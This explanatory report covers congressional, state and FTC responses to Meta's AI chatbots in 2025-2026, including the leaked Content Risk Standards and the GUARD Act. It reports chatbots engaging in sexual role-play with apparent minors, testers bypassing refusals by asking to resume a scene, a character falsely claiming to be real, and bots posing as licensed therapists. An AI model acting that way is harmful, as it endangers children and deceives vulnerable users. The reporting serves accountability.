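# How Congress, State Attorneys General and the FTC Responded to Meta's AI Characters' Conduct with Minors in 2025

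## What Meta's chatbots were allowed to say to minors, and what Meta changed

Meta Platforms, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, runs artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots inside those apps. In 2025, two investigations by the reporter Jeff Horwitz found that the chatbots could hold romantic or sexual conversations with minors, and that an internal Meta rulebook had allowed some of this. The Wall Street Journal published the first, *Meta's 'Digital Companions' Will Talk Sex With Users—Even Children* (2025), on 26 April. The news agency Reuters published the second on 14 August. It was part of a body of work that won a Pulitzer Prize and is reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

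In response, U.S. senators demanded records from Meta. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of their states, warned and investigated the company and pursued it in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, ordered it to answer questions for a study.

Meta had more than one kind of chatbot, and teenagers could use some kinds more freely than others. The company's written rules did not always match what its chatbots did.

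### AI characters and the Meta AI assistant

An AI character is a chatbot persona with its own name and manner, which people message much as they would a friend. Meta has made some itself. It launched 28 in the autumn of 2023, many of them tied to celebrities, and deleted them within a year. Users make most of the characters, using AI Studio, a tool that Meta began opening to people in the United States on 29 July 2024 (Meta, 2024). The user picks a template or starts from scratch, chooses a name, personality, tone and picture, and then keeps the character private, shares it with friends or followers, or makes it public. Meta's launch examples included a guide to local dining customs, an adviser on camera lenses and a dog that offers affirmations. Influencers could also build a version of themselves to answer fans' messages.

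Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant, is built into the search bar of Meta's apps, and people use it to look things up, work on ideas or chat. Nearly a billion people used it each month by May 2025, according to a letter from attorneys general published by the South Carolina Attorney General (2025). The assistant and the characters run on the same technology, and in practice the distinction between them became less clear because Meta AI could speak in celebrities' voices and would take on a role when a user asked. The distinction still matters because several of Meta's later restrictions applied to the characters and left the assistant available.

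In early 2025 anyone aged 13 or over could use Meta AI, but teenagers' access to the characters is less clear. The Wall Street Journal, citing employees and internal documents, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed in late 2024 to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters. He agreed after a long internal lobbying campaign, having first vetoed a proposal to limit "companionship" chatbots to older teens. A Meta spokesman denied that Zuckerberg had resisted safeguards. Yet The Decoder (2025) reported that in late August 2025 Meta was still closing off particular characters to minors, including "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", so the earlier bar was apparently incomplete or had not lasted. The bar also did nothing on its own about minors who had registered as adults.

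### What the Journal's testers found

Horwitz's first investigation grew out of worries among Meta's staff. People who had worked on the chatbots told the Journal that Meta loosened their limits after Zuckerberg complained in 2023 that the product team was too cautious. One of the changes exempted romantic role-play from the ban on explicit content. Meta made it even though staff objected that it would give minors access to sexual role-play and adults access to characters posing as minors.

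Beginning in January 2025, the Journal held hundreds of test conversations over several months with Meta AI, including its celebrity voices, and with a wide range of user-made characters. The testers posed as users of different ages. Some accounts were registered on Instagram as belonging to a 13-year-old, and in some chats the tester began by stating an age and school grade.

Both kinds of chatbot would take part in sexual role-play with a user who appeared to be underage, and sometimes escalated it. Meta AI routinely worked the user's age into the scene. It often refused at first or steered towards something innocent, but the testers could regularly get past this by asking it to go back to the previous scene. Characters that posed as minors would also engage in sexual scenarios with adults, and some of the more sexualised ones turned the conversation towards sex themselves.

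Tests of this sort show what a chatbot will do when a user pushes it, but not how often that happens. Meta objected on roughly that ground, calling the tests manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use its products. A spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the use described was "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The objection is fair against any claim about typical use, but weaker against the finding that the safeguards failed, because Meta's staff had found the same thing. One employee had written in an internal note that the AI would break its rules and produce inappropriate content within a few prompts, even after the user said they were 13.

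Meta still changed the products. It built a separate version of Meta AI that would not go beyond kissing for accounts registered to teens, and it sharply curbed explicit audio in the celebrity voices. Adults could still engage in romantic role-play. Shortly before publication, the Journal found that Meta AI still often went along with sexual scenarios when users said they were underage, so the fix seems to have depended on the age registered to the account, not the age users gave in the chat.

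### What the Content Risk Standards permitted

The Journal had described Meta's rules mostly from the accounts of people who worked with them. Horwitz, who moved to Reuters that summer, then obtained the rules themselves. His report, *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with children*, covered an internal document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, including the company's chief ethicist. It applied to Meta AI and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

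Meta's employees and contractors used the document to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained the chatbots. The standards stated that acceptable answers were not necessarily ideal or even preferable. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz explained that an acceptable answer was one that gave the trainers no reason to adjust the model.

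On minors, the text that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint gives these rules:

- A chatbot could engage a child in conversations that were "romantic or sensual".
- It could describe a child in terms that showed the child's attractiveness. The worked example concerned an eight-year-old.
- It could take part in romantic role-play with a minor, and some of the sample lines marked acceptable described physical intimacy.
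- It could not describe a child under 13 in terms indicating that the child was sexually desirable.

The last rule specifies an age, which would be unnecessary unless "child" also covered people older than 12. (The FTC, by contrast, counts only those under 13 as children and calls those from 13 to 17 teens.) Reuters quoted no equivalent limit for teens, the only minors Meta officially allowed to use these products. Horwitz also found no rule against a chatbot claiming to be a real person or proposing to meet a user.

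Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters asked about them in early August, and that such conversations should never have been allowed. He called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", according to Global News' version of the report, *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. He said those policies banned content that sexualises children and sexualised role-play between adults and minors, but conceded that Meta's enforcement had been inconsistent. The company did not change the rules that let chatbots engage in romantic role-play with adults. It also declined to give Reuters the revised document, and senators soon demanded every version of the document.

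It is unclear how far to believe the explanation that this was an error. It seems most likely that somebody wrote the rules deliberately, because the passages included a general permission, sample answers and a written reason why one of those answers was acceptable, in a manual that people were using to train the product. It is less certain who above them knew. A lawyer or an ethicist can sign off a 200-page document without reading every example, so the approvals do not prove that senior people chose these particular rules. Horwitz told Hendrix that Meta said its higher-ups never really intended to authorise such conversations, but that the text itself was "crystal clear". Internal messages later disclosed in court bear on what senior people knew.

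The Standards show what Meta's trainers were permitted to accept, but Reuters printed no conversation between a chatbot and an actual minor. The conversations in its companion report involved adults, including Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired man of 76 who died in March 2025 after a fall on his way to meet "Big sis Billie", a character made by Meta that had assured him it was real. The Journal recorded chatbots in sexual conversations with reporters posing as minors, and some of these were more graphic than anything in the passages Reuters quoted. The written rules therefore allowed the romantic talk, but at least some of the explicit talk looks like a failure to enforce them, which is also how the employee's internal note described it. Neither investigation could determine how many real teenagers had such conversations.

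### What Meta changed for teenagers

Deleting the passages from the manual did not by itself change models that Meta had already trained. Two weeks later, on 29 August 2025, Stone said that Meta was training its systems to avoid flirtatious conversations and discussions of self-harm and suicide with minors, and was temporarily limiting minors' access to certain AI characters. Singh (2025), in *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*, quoted him calling these measures temporary while the company worked on longer-term ones. Teens would keep access only to characters focused on education and creativity, and the chatbots would direct them to professional help on sensitive subjects. Another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder.

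Meta's new limits on discussing self-harm followed a Washington Post report that its chatbots were coaching teen accounts on suicide, as MediaPost's *Meta Responds To Child Safety Concerns With AI Chatbot Training* noted. Meta acknowledged that it had allowed its chatbots to discuss self-harm, suicide, disordered eating and romance with teens, and described the new limits as "an extra precaution".

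In late September the news site Business Insider obtained, through another leak, the guidelines that contractors were now using. They prohibited advice about intimacy to minors and romantic role-play if the user was a minor or asked the chatbot to play one, according to TechBriefly (2025). They also barred any content that enabled, encouraged or endorsed child sexual abuse. The ban on romantic role-play reversed, on paper, the earlier rule that had caused the controversy.

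On 17 October, the head of Instagram and Meta's chief AI officer announced longer-term measures in the form of new parental controls in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025). Parents would be able to switch off a teen's one-to-one chats with all AI characters or block particular ones, and would see the topics the teen discussed with the characters and with Meta AI. They would not be able to switch off the Meta AI assistant itself (Associated Press, 2025). The controls were to begin on Instagram early in 2026, in English, in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia.

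In the same post, Meta described the protections it said were already in place. Teens could use only a limited group of characters, on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. Parents could see whether a teen was chatting with characters and could limit total time on an app to as little as 15 minutes a day. Meta also said it used AI to identify teens who claimed to be adults and place them under the same protections. It had begun to model its chatbots' answers to teens on film ratings for ages 13 and up. In April 2026, after an agreement with the MPA, the American film industry's trade association, Meta added a notice that the association was not involved in this and did not endorse it.

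On 23 January 2026, before the new controls arrived, Meta announced in an update to Mosseri and Wang's post that teens everywhere would lose access to AI characters in the coming weeks, until a new version was ready. The pause covered anyone who had given a teen's birthday and anyone Meta's software identified as a likely teen. Teens could still use Meta AI. The new characters for teens would again be limited to topics like education, sport and hobbies, according to *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters* (Diallo, 2026).

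Meta said it was pausing teens' access because it was building a better version of the characters and wanted the parental controls to apply to that version from the start. This is plausible, but it does not explain why teens had to lose the existing characters in the meantime, when Meta had said in October that these were already limited to suitable topics. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) mentioned the decision alongside the FTC's inquiry, an investigation by the Texas attorney general and a trial in New Mexico that was due to start within weeks. Meta did not cite any of these as a reason, and the timing alone cannot show that they influenced the decision.

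Meta's later changes mostly concerned the assistant. In July 2026 the company said it would alert parents if a teen's AI chats suggested a risk of suicide, according to ABC News' *Meta says it will alert parents* (2026). On 26 August it announced an agreement with attorneys general about teens. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives the number of attorneys general as 51, while the version for investors, Meta (2026), gives it as 52.

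On 10 August 2026 Meta stopped people of any age from creating or editing characters in AI Studio, the tool used to make most of them, because it wanted to concentrate on products powered by its newer Muse Spark model. Existing characters stayed active. Meta did not present the change as a safety measure, and its notice does not mention teens. The January pause on teens' access to the characters appears to have still been in place, since the post that announced it, which Meta updated again in April, does not record that access was restored.

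That left Meta AI as the chatbot teenagers could still use. In October 2026, Meta brought parental supervision to the Meta AI app worldwide, with tools for restricting a teen's activity there, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). Hutchinson reported in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (2026) that parents can see the topics their children have asked about but not the conversations.

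## The Senate: Hawley's investigation and the senators' letters

Senators were asking Meta for records months before Reuters revealed the Content Risk Standards. Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut) wrote to Zuckerberg on 29 April 2025, three days after the Journal's report. Blackburn and Blumenthal (2025) called on Meta to stop deploying chatbots that could have any sexual or romantic conversation with minors. They also asked the company to provide, by 13 May, documents showing how it had made its decisions about these systems, including all relevant internal and external communications. Six House Democrats made a similar request and asked for answers by 6 June, according to the Office of Representative Kathy Castor's *U.S. Rep. Kathy Castor Leads Colleagues in Urging Meta Halt Deployment*.

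If Meta had fully answered Blackburn and Blumenthal, it would probably have included the Standards, because its trainers used that document. Instead, the public learned of it from Reuters in August.

### Hawley's demand for records

Senator Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism, opened an investigation on 15 August, the day after Reuters published its report. Godoy (2025) reported for Reuters that Republicans and Democrats in Congress had expressed alarm. In *Kids Deserve Protection* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley complained that Meta had retracted the passages on romance with children only after it "got CAUGHT".

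In his letter to Zuckerberg, Hawley (2025) said the subcommittee would examine whether Meta's generative AI products enabled exploitation, deception or other criminal harms to children. It would also examine whether Meta had misled the public or regulators about its safeguards. He wanted to know who had approved the rules, how long they had been in effect and what Meta had done to stop the conduct. He gave the company until 19 September to produce five categories of material:

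- **The Standards themselves:** every draft, marked-up copy and final version, with regional variants and the policies that came before and after.
- **Scope and enforcement:** a list of the products and models under the Standards, the guides for enforcing them, known gaps, and all controls for minors, including what Meta does when it does not know a user's age.
- **Risk reviews and incidents:** safety reviews, incident logs and reports from red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) that mentioned minors, sexual or romantic role-play, in-person meetings, medical advice, self-harm or criminal exploitation. Hawley also wanted whatever senior leaders had received on these risks.
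- **Public claims:** drafts, talking points and statements to users, advertisers, app stores, the FTC, Congress and other authorities about minors' safety and the limits on medical advice.
- **Changes to the rules:** records showing who decided to remove or revise parts of the Standards, when and why, and what Meta then changed in its products.

These records could have helped test Meta's explanation that the passages were an error. Successive drafts would show when the permission for romantic talk entered the manual and whether anyone objected. Comparing the internal risk reports with the public claims would help show whether Meta had misled anyone. Hawley did not request approval records separately, and his last category covers the decision to change the rules, so evidence of who first approved them would have had to come from the drafts and the briefings for senior leaders.

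Hawley also told Meta to preserve all relevant material immediately, including email, Messenger and Slack messages, texts, and anything on personal devices that staff used for company business.

Hawley's letter was worded as an order, but no court will enforce a document demand made in a letter from a subcommittee chairman. A company can decline to answer, answer in part or answer late without breaking the law. The chairman's leverage is mostly publicity and the possibility of further action. The instruction to preserve records had somewhat more legal weight, because destroying documents to obstruct a congressional inquiry can be a federal crime. Knowingly giving false answers to an inquiry can also be a federal crime.

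A subpoena would have legally required Meta to comply with Hawley's request, but he could not have issued one alone. Senate committee rules generally require a vote or the agreement of the senior member from the other party. If Meta had defied a subpoena, the Senate could have referred the matter for prosecution as contempt of Congress or asked a federal court to order compliance. Either course can take a long time, and neither would have allowed senators to fine Meta for what its chatbots did or order it to change them.

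### What other senators asked for

Four days after Hawley's letter, ten senators, including Hawley, sent Meta eleven questions to answer by 1 September. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, and Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, led the group. The senators mostly sought promises and explanations (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2025). In four questions beginning "Will you commit", they asked Meta to promise that its chatbots would not attempt romantic relationships with children, and that the company would make it clearer to children that the personas were not human, not target advertising at users under 18, and spend more on research into chatbots' effects on children.

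The senators also asked about product design, including how Meta weighed safety measures against getting a product to market, how long it thought minors should spend with chatbots, and whether it referred children at risk of self-harm to help. Only two of their questions overlapped much with Hawley's investigation. In those, they asked for the updated policies and the changes made in 2025, and asked which people or teams had to approve the original policies on chatbot use by minors.

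Meta could have met much of this request with a few pages of assurances, whereas Hawley's required it to search its files. But assurances were arguably easier to get, and the public could later compare them with what Meta did. Meta's public response, reported in *Senators press Meta on AI chatbots* (Chalfant, 2025), repeated what it had told Reuters and left most of the eleven questions unanswered.

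In September 2023, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, asked Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots and asked whether it had studied the chatbots' social and emotional effects on younger users. In *Letter to Meta on AI Chatbots*, Markey (2025) wrote that Meta had disregarded the request and ignored the question about research. He inferred that the company was either hiding such research or not doing it. Meta did reply in October 2023, however, and confirmed that it trained its AI on teenagers' conversations, a practice it was willing to defend.

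Markey's new letter, dated 8 September 2025, repeated his request that Meta halt minors' access to its chatbots until it could show that the chatbots would not put minors' privacy and safety at risk. He also requested a copy of the Content Risk Standards and asked how Meta added examples to the document, who approved them and whether red-teamers used it. These requests were more precise than Hawley's questions about approval. Markey wanted answers by 29 September. Neither he nor the Schatz and Britt group appears to have published a written reply from Meta.

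### The hearing and the wider investigation

Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on 16 September, three days before Meta's deadline. AI safety experts, psychologists and three parents testified. The Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Chairman Hawley Exposes AI Chatbots for Harming Children* (2025) described the hearing as covering chatbots "like Character.AI, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta".

The testimony Hawley's office quoted was about Character.AI, a separate company's app for talking to invented characters. A mother testifying as "Jane Doe" said her teenage son had downloaded it when Apple's store rated it for ages 12 and up. Within months, she said, he had daily panic attacks, paranoia and homicidal thoughts, lost 20 pounds, and cut his arm open in front of his family. Her account shows how serious such a case can be and how little a parent may know about the risk. It doesn't establish by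 itself how much of her son's decline the chatbot caused, and it isn't evidence about Meta's AI characters.

Zuckerberg turned down the invitation to testify, and Hawley repeated it after the hearing. Without a subpoena, Zuckerberg was free to refuse.

Two days after the hearing, Hawley sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, and a second one to Meta (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025). The companies had until 17 October to respond. *Hawley Letter to Meta* (Hawley, 2025) listed fourteen items, covering research on harm to children, features meant to keep users engaged, safeguards, user numbers, and daytime and nighttime hours of use. In one, he asked for every instance in which Meta's chatbots had encouraged, or failed to block, sexual interactions with children or teens, or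 content on self-harm, suicide or eating disorders. A complete answer would have done much to show how many real teenagers had conversations like those of the Journal's testers.

The second letter was less tailored to Meta than the first. Its list of items does not mention the Content Risk Standards, and it refers to users "in the State", which makes little sense in a Senate letter and suggests that the list was adapted from a state investigation. Hawley also wrote, without giving a source, that more than 70 percent of American children were using AI chatbots. The figure resembles one that Markey cited from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, but that survey made a narrower claim, that 72 percent of teens had used a companion chatbot at least once. Widening the inquiry let Hawley examine harms across the industry, but it also moved the focus away from who at Meta had approved particular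 rules.

It is unclear what Meta handed over. In a November 2025 update to *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta's AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, a post on an AI consultancy's blog, Werner (2025) wrote that Meta had produced some material but missed the deadline for full compliance, and that Hawley had raised the possibility of subpoenas. Werner gave no source for this, so it deserves little weight. As of December 2026, there is no public record that the subcommittee subpoenaed Meta, published a report or announced any findings. What evidence there is about who approved teenagers' access to the characters came from New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta.

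### Whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's words

At the end of the hearing, Hawley said that AI companies would not change until they had to face a jury, and that he had introduced legislation to let victims and their parents sue. Whether families could already sue depends partly on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Because of this law, people generally cannot sue Facebook over a user's defamatory post.

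A chatbot's reply is harder to classify. Under Section 230, anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it and loses protection for it. Opponents of immunity argue that a company's own model composes the reply, so no other speaker is responsible for it. The argument for immunity is that the model is a tool for processing other people's content, because it works from text other people wrote and responds to a user's prompts. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat who co-wrote Section 230 and also signed the Schatz and Britt letter, said after the Reuters report that the law should not protect companies' generative AI chatbots.

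The case against immunity seems stronger, at least for Meta's own characters, because nobody outside the company wrote Big sis Billie's assurances that she was real. The case is less clear for characters made in AI Studio, where a user chooses the name and personality but Meta's model writes the replies. If a user had designed a character to be sexual, Meta could argue that the user was responsible for the content, but it would still have to explain why its model played that role with a minor. Losing Section 230 protection would not by itself make Meta liable. A family would still have to prove its claim, and Meta could argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output.

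In 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill stating that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, but it did not become law. Their next bill on chatbots dealt with minors directly.

### The GUARD Act

Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025, with Blumenthal as a co-sponsor. By May 2026 it had 19 co-sponsors from both parties, including Britt and Blackburn, according to the bill's U.S. Senate record, *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2026* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Blake Moore, a Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, introduced an essentially identical bill in the House.

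The bill would ban companies from giving anyone under 18 access to an "AI companion". It would also require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal offences for companies whose chatbots engage minors in sexually explicit conduct or push them towards suicide or violence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, while parents of children who had died or harmed themselves watched, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The committee replaced the whole text first. Both versions appear in the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025), and they differ in ways that matter for the objections:

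| | Original text, October 2025 | Committee text, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is an AI | At the start of a conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of a conversation |
| Sexual offence | Designing, developing or offering a chatbot despite a risk that it solicits minors into sexually explicit conduct | Offering a chatbot that engages minors in such conduct, or erotically describes or simulates it to them |
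| Self-harm and violence offence | Applies whatever the user's age | Applies to minors only |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 for each offence or violation | $250,000 for each offence or violation |
| U.S. Attorney General's powers | Lawsuits, regulations and subpoenas | Lawsuits and narrower regulations |

Both criminal offences would require the company to have acted knowingly or with reckless disregard. Section 230 would not be a defence to prosecution, because it does not limit federal criminal law. State attorneys general could sue for court orders to stop violations of the age-check, disclosure and access rules. State laws that are at least as protective would remain in force.

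Most of Meta's AI characters would probably count as AI companions under the committee text. The term covers a chatbot that presents a persistent persona, holds itself out as a fictional character or social entity, and simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. A character that only gives sports tips might fall outside the definition. Meta AI is a harder case, because the term also covers a chatbot without a persona if it simulates emotional interaction and responds to a user's emotional disclosures.

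The "romantic or sensual" chats that the Standards permitted would often fall short of sexually explicit conduct, so the ban on companions would do more to prevent them than the criminal offence. Meta had already suspended teenagers' access to its characters in January 2026, but it could reverse that decision. The bill would prevent it from doing so. Entering a date of birth would no longer be enough to prove a user's age. Companies would have to freeze existing companion accounts until the holders proved they were adults, for instance with identity documents, bank details, or age information from an app store or a phone's operating system.

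### Objections, replies and the bill's progress

Critics objected first to the age checks. NetChoice, a technology trade group, called the bill an "overinclusive, blunt mechanism" in a statement that Roll Call quoted. Its vice president Amy Bos argued that companies would have to build up stores of sensitive personal data that criminals would want to steal. Nazzaro quoted free speech and privacy groups, which objected that requiring all Americans to provide identification before using a chatbot would burden their rights of speech and association. Civil liberties and privacy advocates also considered the wording too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*.

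The committee's changes partly met these objections. Adults could use an ordinary chatbot without proving their age, and those who wanted a companion chatbot would have alternatives to showing a company an identity document. The bill also limits companies to the data they need for the check, requires them to protect it, and forbids them to sell or share it. These rules reduce the risk of a breach but cannot remove it, since adults would still have to prove their age to someone to use a companion chatbot.

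The ban itself raises a separate constitutional problem. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argued in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that the bill would probably not survive in court because its restrictions on speech are broad and based on content. NetChoice has won some of its challenges to state age-verification laws, at least temporarily. The bill's drafters seem to have expected a challenge. They described protecting children from these chatbots as a "compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use in their strictest test for limits on speech, and the committee added a clause to keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down part of it.

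ITIF also objected that the bill does not let parents consent to a child's use of a companion. The committee did not change this. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, another ITIF publication, Ambrose (2026) accepted that recent suicides and other tragedies showed a need for regulation, but preferred parental controls and an optional setting on a child's device that would tell apps the user was underage. Ambrose partly endorsed the CHATBOT Act, which Schatz and the Republican Ted Cruz introduced in April 2026. It would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings, and switch off rewards and notifications. Schatz, who had led the August letter with Britt, did not co-sponsor the GUARD Act.

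Parental controls would leave families more choice, but they depend on parents knowing that chatbots can be risky. "Jane Doe" testified that she had no idea what a chatbot could do until she saw its effect on her son. A ban would not depend on parents' knowledge, but it would also take AI companions away from teenagers who use them without harm.

In public, the sponsors mostly answered their critics by pointing to the families. Blumenthal called the issue "a matter of life or death" in his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. In *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley told Fox News that the committee had voted 22–0 despite a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". He demanded that Senate Majority Leader John Thune bring the bill to an immediate vote and threatened to force one.

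The bill went onto the Senate's calendar on 11 May 2026, and there is no record of a full Senate vote by December. Committee support does not guarantee floor time, and most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before the November elections, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By then, Hawley and Blumenthal were also pressing congressional leaders for a vote on a different bill, to assess and monitor AI systems.

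The two chambers also disagreed about how to protect children online. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that in August 2026 a Senate committee advanced four other proposals, on addictive design and chatbots, which conflicted with a package the House had already passed and several senators had called "toothless". The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn and Blumenthal had promoted in their April 2025 letter, had not passed either. In November 2026, 45 attorneys general were still urging Congress to adopt the Senate version, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort* (2026).

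## The state attorneys general: a joint warning, a Texas investigation and the court cases

The attorneys general urging Congress to act already had state consumer protection laws they could use against Meta. Every state bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can enforce the ban. These laws are broad enough to cover a company that misleads customers about a product's safety, even if the law predates that kind of product.

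An attorney general often begins with a civil investigative demand, an order to hand over documents or answer questions. Courts can enforce these demands, but they would not enforce Hawley's letters. If the state then sues, it can obtain internal records through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant evidence. It can also ask for financial penalties and an order making the company change its conduct. New Mexico's maximum penalty is $5,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law*, which is trivial for Meta unless a jury finds tens of thousands of violations. But the state has to prove its case, the company can appeal, and the order normally covers only one state.

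### The joint letters

Twenty-eight attorneys general, led by Alan Wilson of South Carolina, wrote to Meta in May 2025, a month after the Journal's report. They asked whether Meta had intentionally removed safeguards to allow sexual role-play with minors, whether its chatbots could still do this, and whether it planned to stop them. They wanted answers by 10 June, according to the Tennessee Attorney General's *TN Attorney General Skrmetti Joins Coalition Urging Meta to Protect Kids* (2025). The letter, which the South Carolina Attorney General published, also alleged that Meta had approved user-made characters that engaged in sexual scenarios and had recommended them as "popular". This allegation matters because recommending a character is Meta's own act, even when a user designed the character.

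The better-known letter followed on 25 August, eleven days after Reuters revealed the Content Risk Standards. Wilson led it with Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, and the attorneys general of 42 states and two territories signed it. The National Association of Attorneys General (2025) published the text. The letter has 13 addressees but went to 12 companies, because it lists both Luka and its product, Replika. Published counts vary because some lists are incomplete. 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* counted 11 and left out Microsoft and Nomi AI, while the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads 44 States* (2025) named 12 and left out Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI.

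The letter went to the whole industry, but Meta was its main example. The attorneys general wrote that Meta had approved AI assistants that would "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. They seem to have combined two of the rules Reuters reported, since the example about an eight-year-old involved describing the child's attractiveness, not role-play. They called themselves "uniformly revolted" and said the conduct appeared to violate their states' criminal laws. They set aside Reuters' other findings, about false and demeaning content, but said many attorneys general would address those separately.

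Their central argument was that conduct which would be unlawful for a person is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". That is hard to dispute morally but harder to apply in criminal law, because crimes such as soliciting a minor generally require a guilty state of mind, and a prosecutor would have to find it in someone at the company, not in the chatbot. The Standards could help prove that state of mind. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), Skrmetti distinguished an algorithm that goes astray, which a company can fix, from guidelines that "affirmatively authorize grooming". Consumer protection law is easier to use, since in many states a business practice can be unfair or deceptive even if nobody intended harm. The attorneys general also pointed towards this kind of law in their letter, telling the companies that they had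 a legal obligation to children "as consumers".

The attorneys general promised to use "every facet" of their authority and ended their letter with "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." They did not ask for documents, set a deadline or require any company to report back. Their evidence was press reports and the allegations in two lawsuits, one against Google and one about Character.AI, and they cited no court finding against any of the companies. The association acknowledged in its announcement that the letter proposed no specific enforcement actions, and described it as notice that the attorneys general were being vigilant.

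A notification can still matter in court because a company that received one would find it harder to argue that it did not know about the risk, and some states impose larger penalties for deliberate violations. Meta announced four days after the letter that it was retraining its chatbots, but it was also under pressure from senators and the press, so the letter's immediate effect is hard to judge. Replika's maker told 404 Media that it had designed its chatbot exclusively for adults. Meta did not immediately comment.

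In December 2025 dozens of attorneys general wrote again to Meta and other AI companies, this time mainly about chatbots that flatter users or reinforce their delusions. They asked for specific safeguards, including independent audits.

### Texas and the chatbots posing as therapists

Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, signed the May letter but not the August one. A week before the August letter, he opened his own investigation of Meta AI Studio and Character.AI on a different subject. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI for Misleading Children* (2025) accused the platforms' chatbots of impersonating licensed mental health professionals and inventing qualifications. Paxton issued civil investigative demands, which the companies could not simply ignore. His announcement also suggested that they might have broken the state's privacy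 laws, as Capriel (2025) noted in *Texas Investigates Meta Over AI Mental Health Services*.

Some evidence already supported the accusation. In April 2025, 404 Media had reported that user-made chatbots on Meta's platforms were posing as licensed therapists and giving false credentials. A false claim to hold a licence is a more conventional consumer protection case than a romantic chat, because it plainly misstates a fact about a service. Meta could answer that it labels its characters as AI and that users wrote the misleading descriptions. The label would not fully answer the accusation, since a teenager might know that a character is software and still believe that a qualified person is responsible for its advice.

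Paxton does not appear to have announced any lawsuit, settlement or findings over AI Studio by December 2026. He settled with Meta for more than $1 billion on 26 August 2026, but the reported terms concerned children's use of its social media platforms. Meta agreed to stricter age checks, a two-hour daily limit for teens and a night-time mode, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). It also agreed to hide likes and to turn off notifications during school hours by default, as San Angelo LIVE!'s *Texas AG Paxton Announces $1 Billion-Plus Meta Settlement* (2026) reported.

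None of these terms deals with chatbots or with claims to offer therapy, so the investigation probably did not shape the settlement. The settlement may still have ended the investigation, because a company that pays to settle often obtains a release, a promise not to sue over certain claims, and a release can cover conduct that the other terms do not address.

### What New Mexico's lawsuit brought to light

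New Mexico got further than any other state on the chatbots, through a lawsuit that initially had little to do with them. Attorney General Raúl Torrez sued Meta in December 2023, more than seven months before AI Studio opened in the United States and well over a year before the Journal published its tests. The New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026) summarises his allegations that Meta misled the public about how safe its platforms were for children, steered minors towards sexual material and predatory adults, failed to check ages effectively, and designed its products to be addictive.

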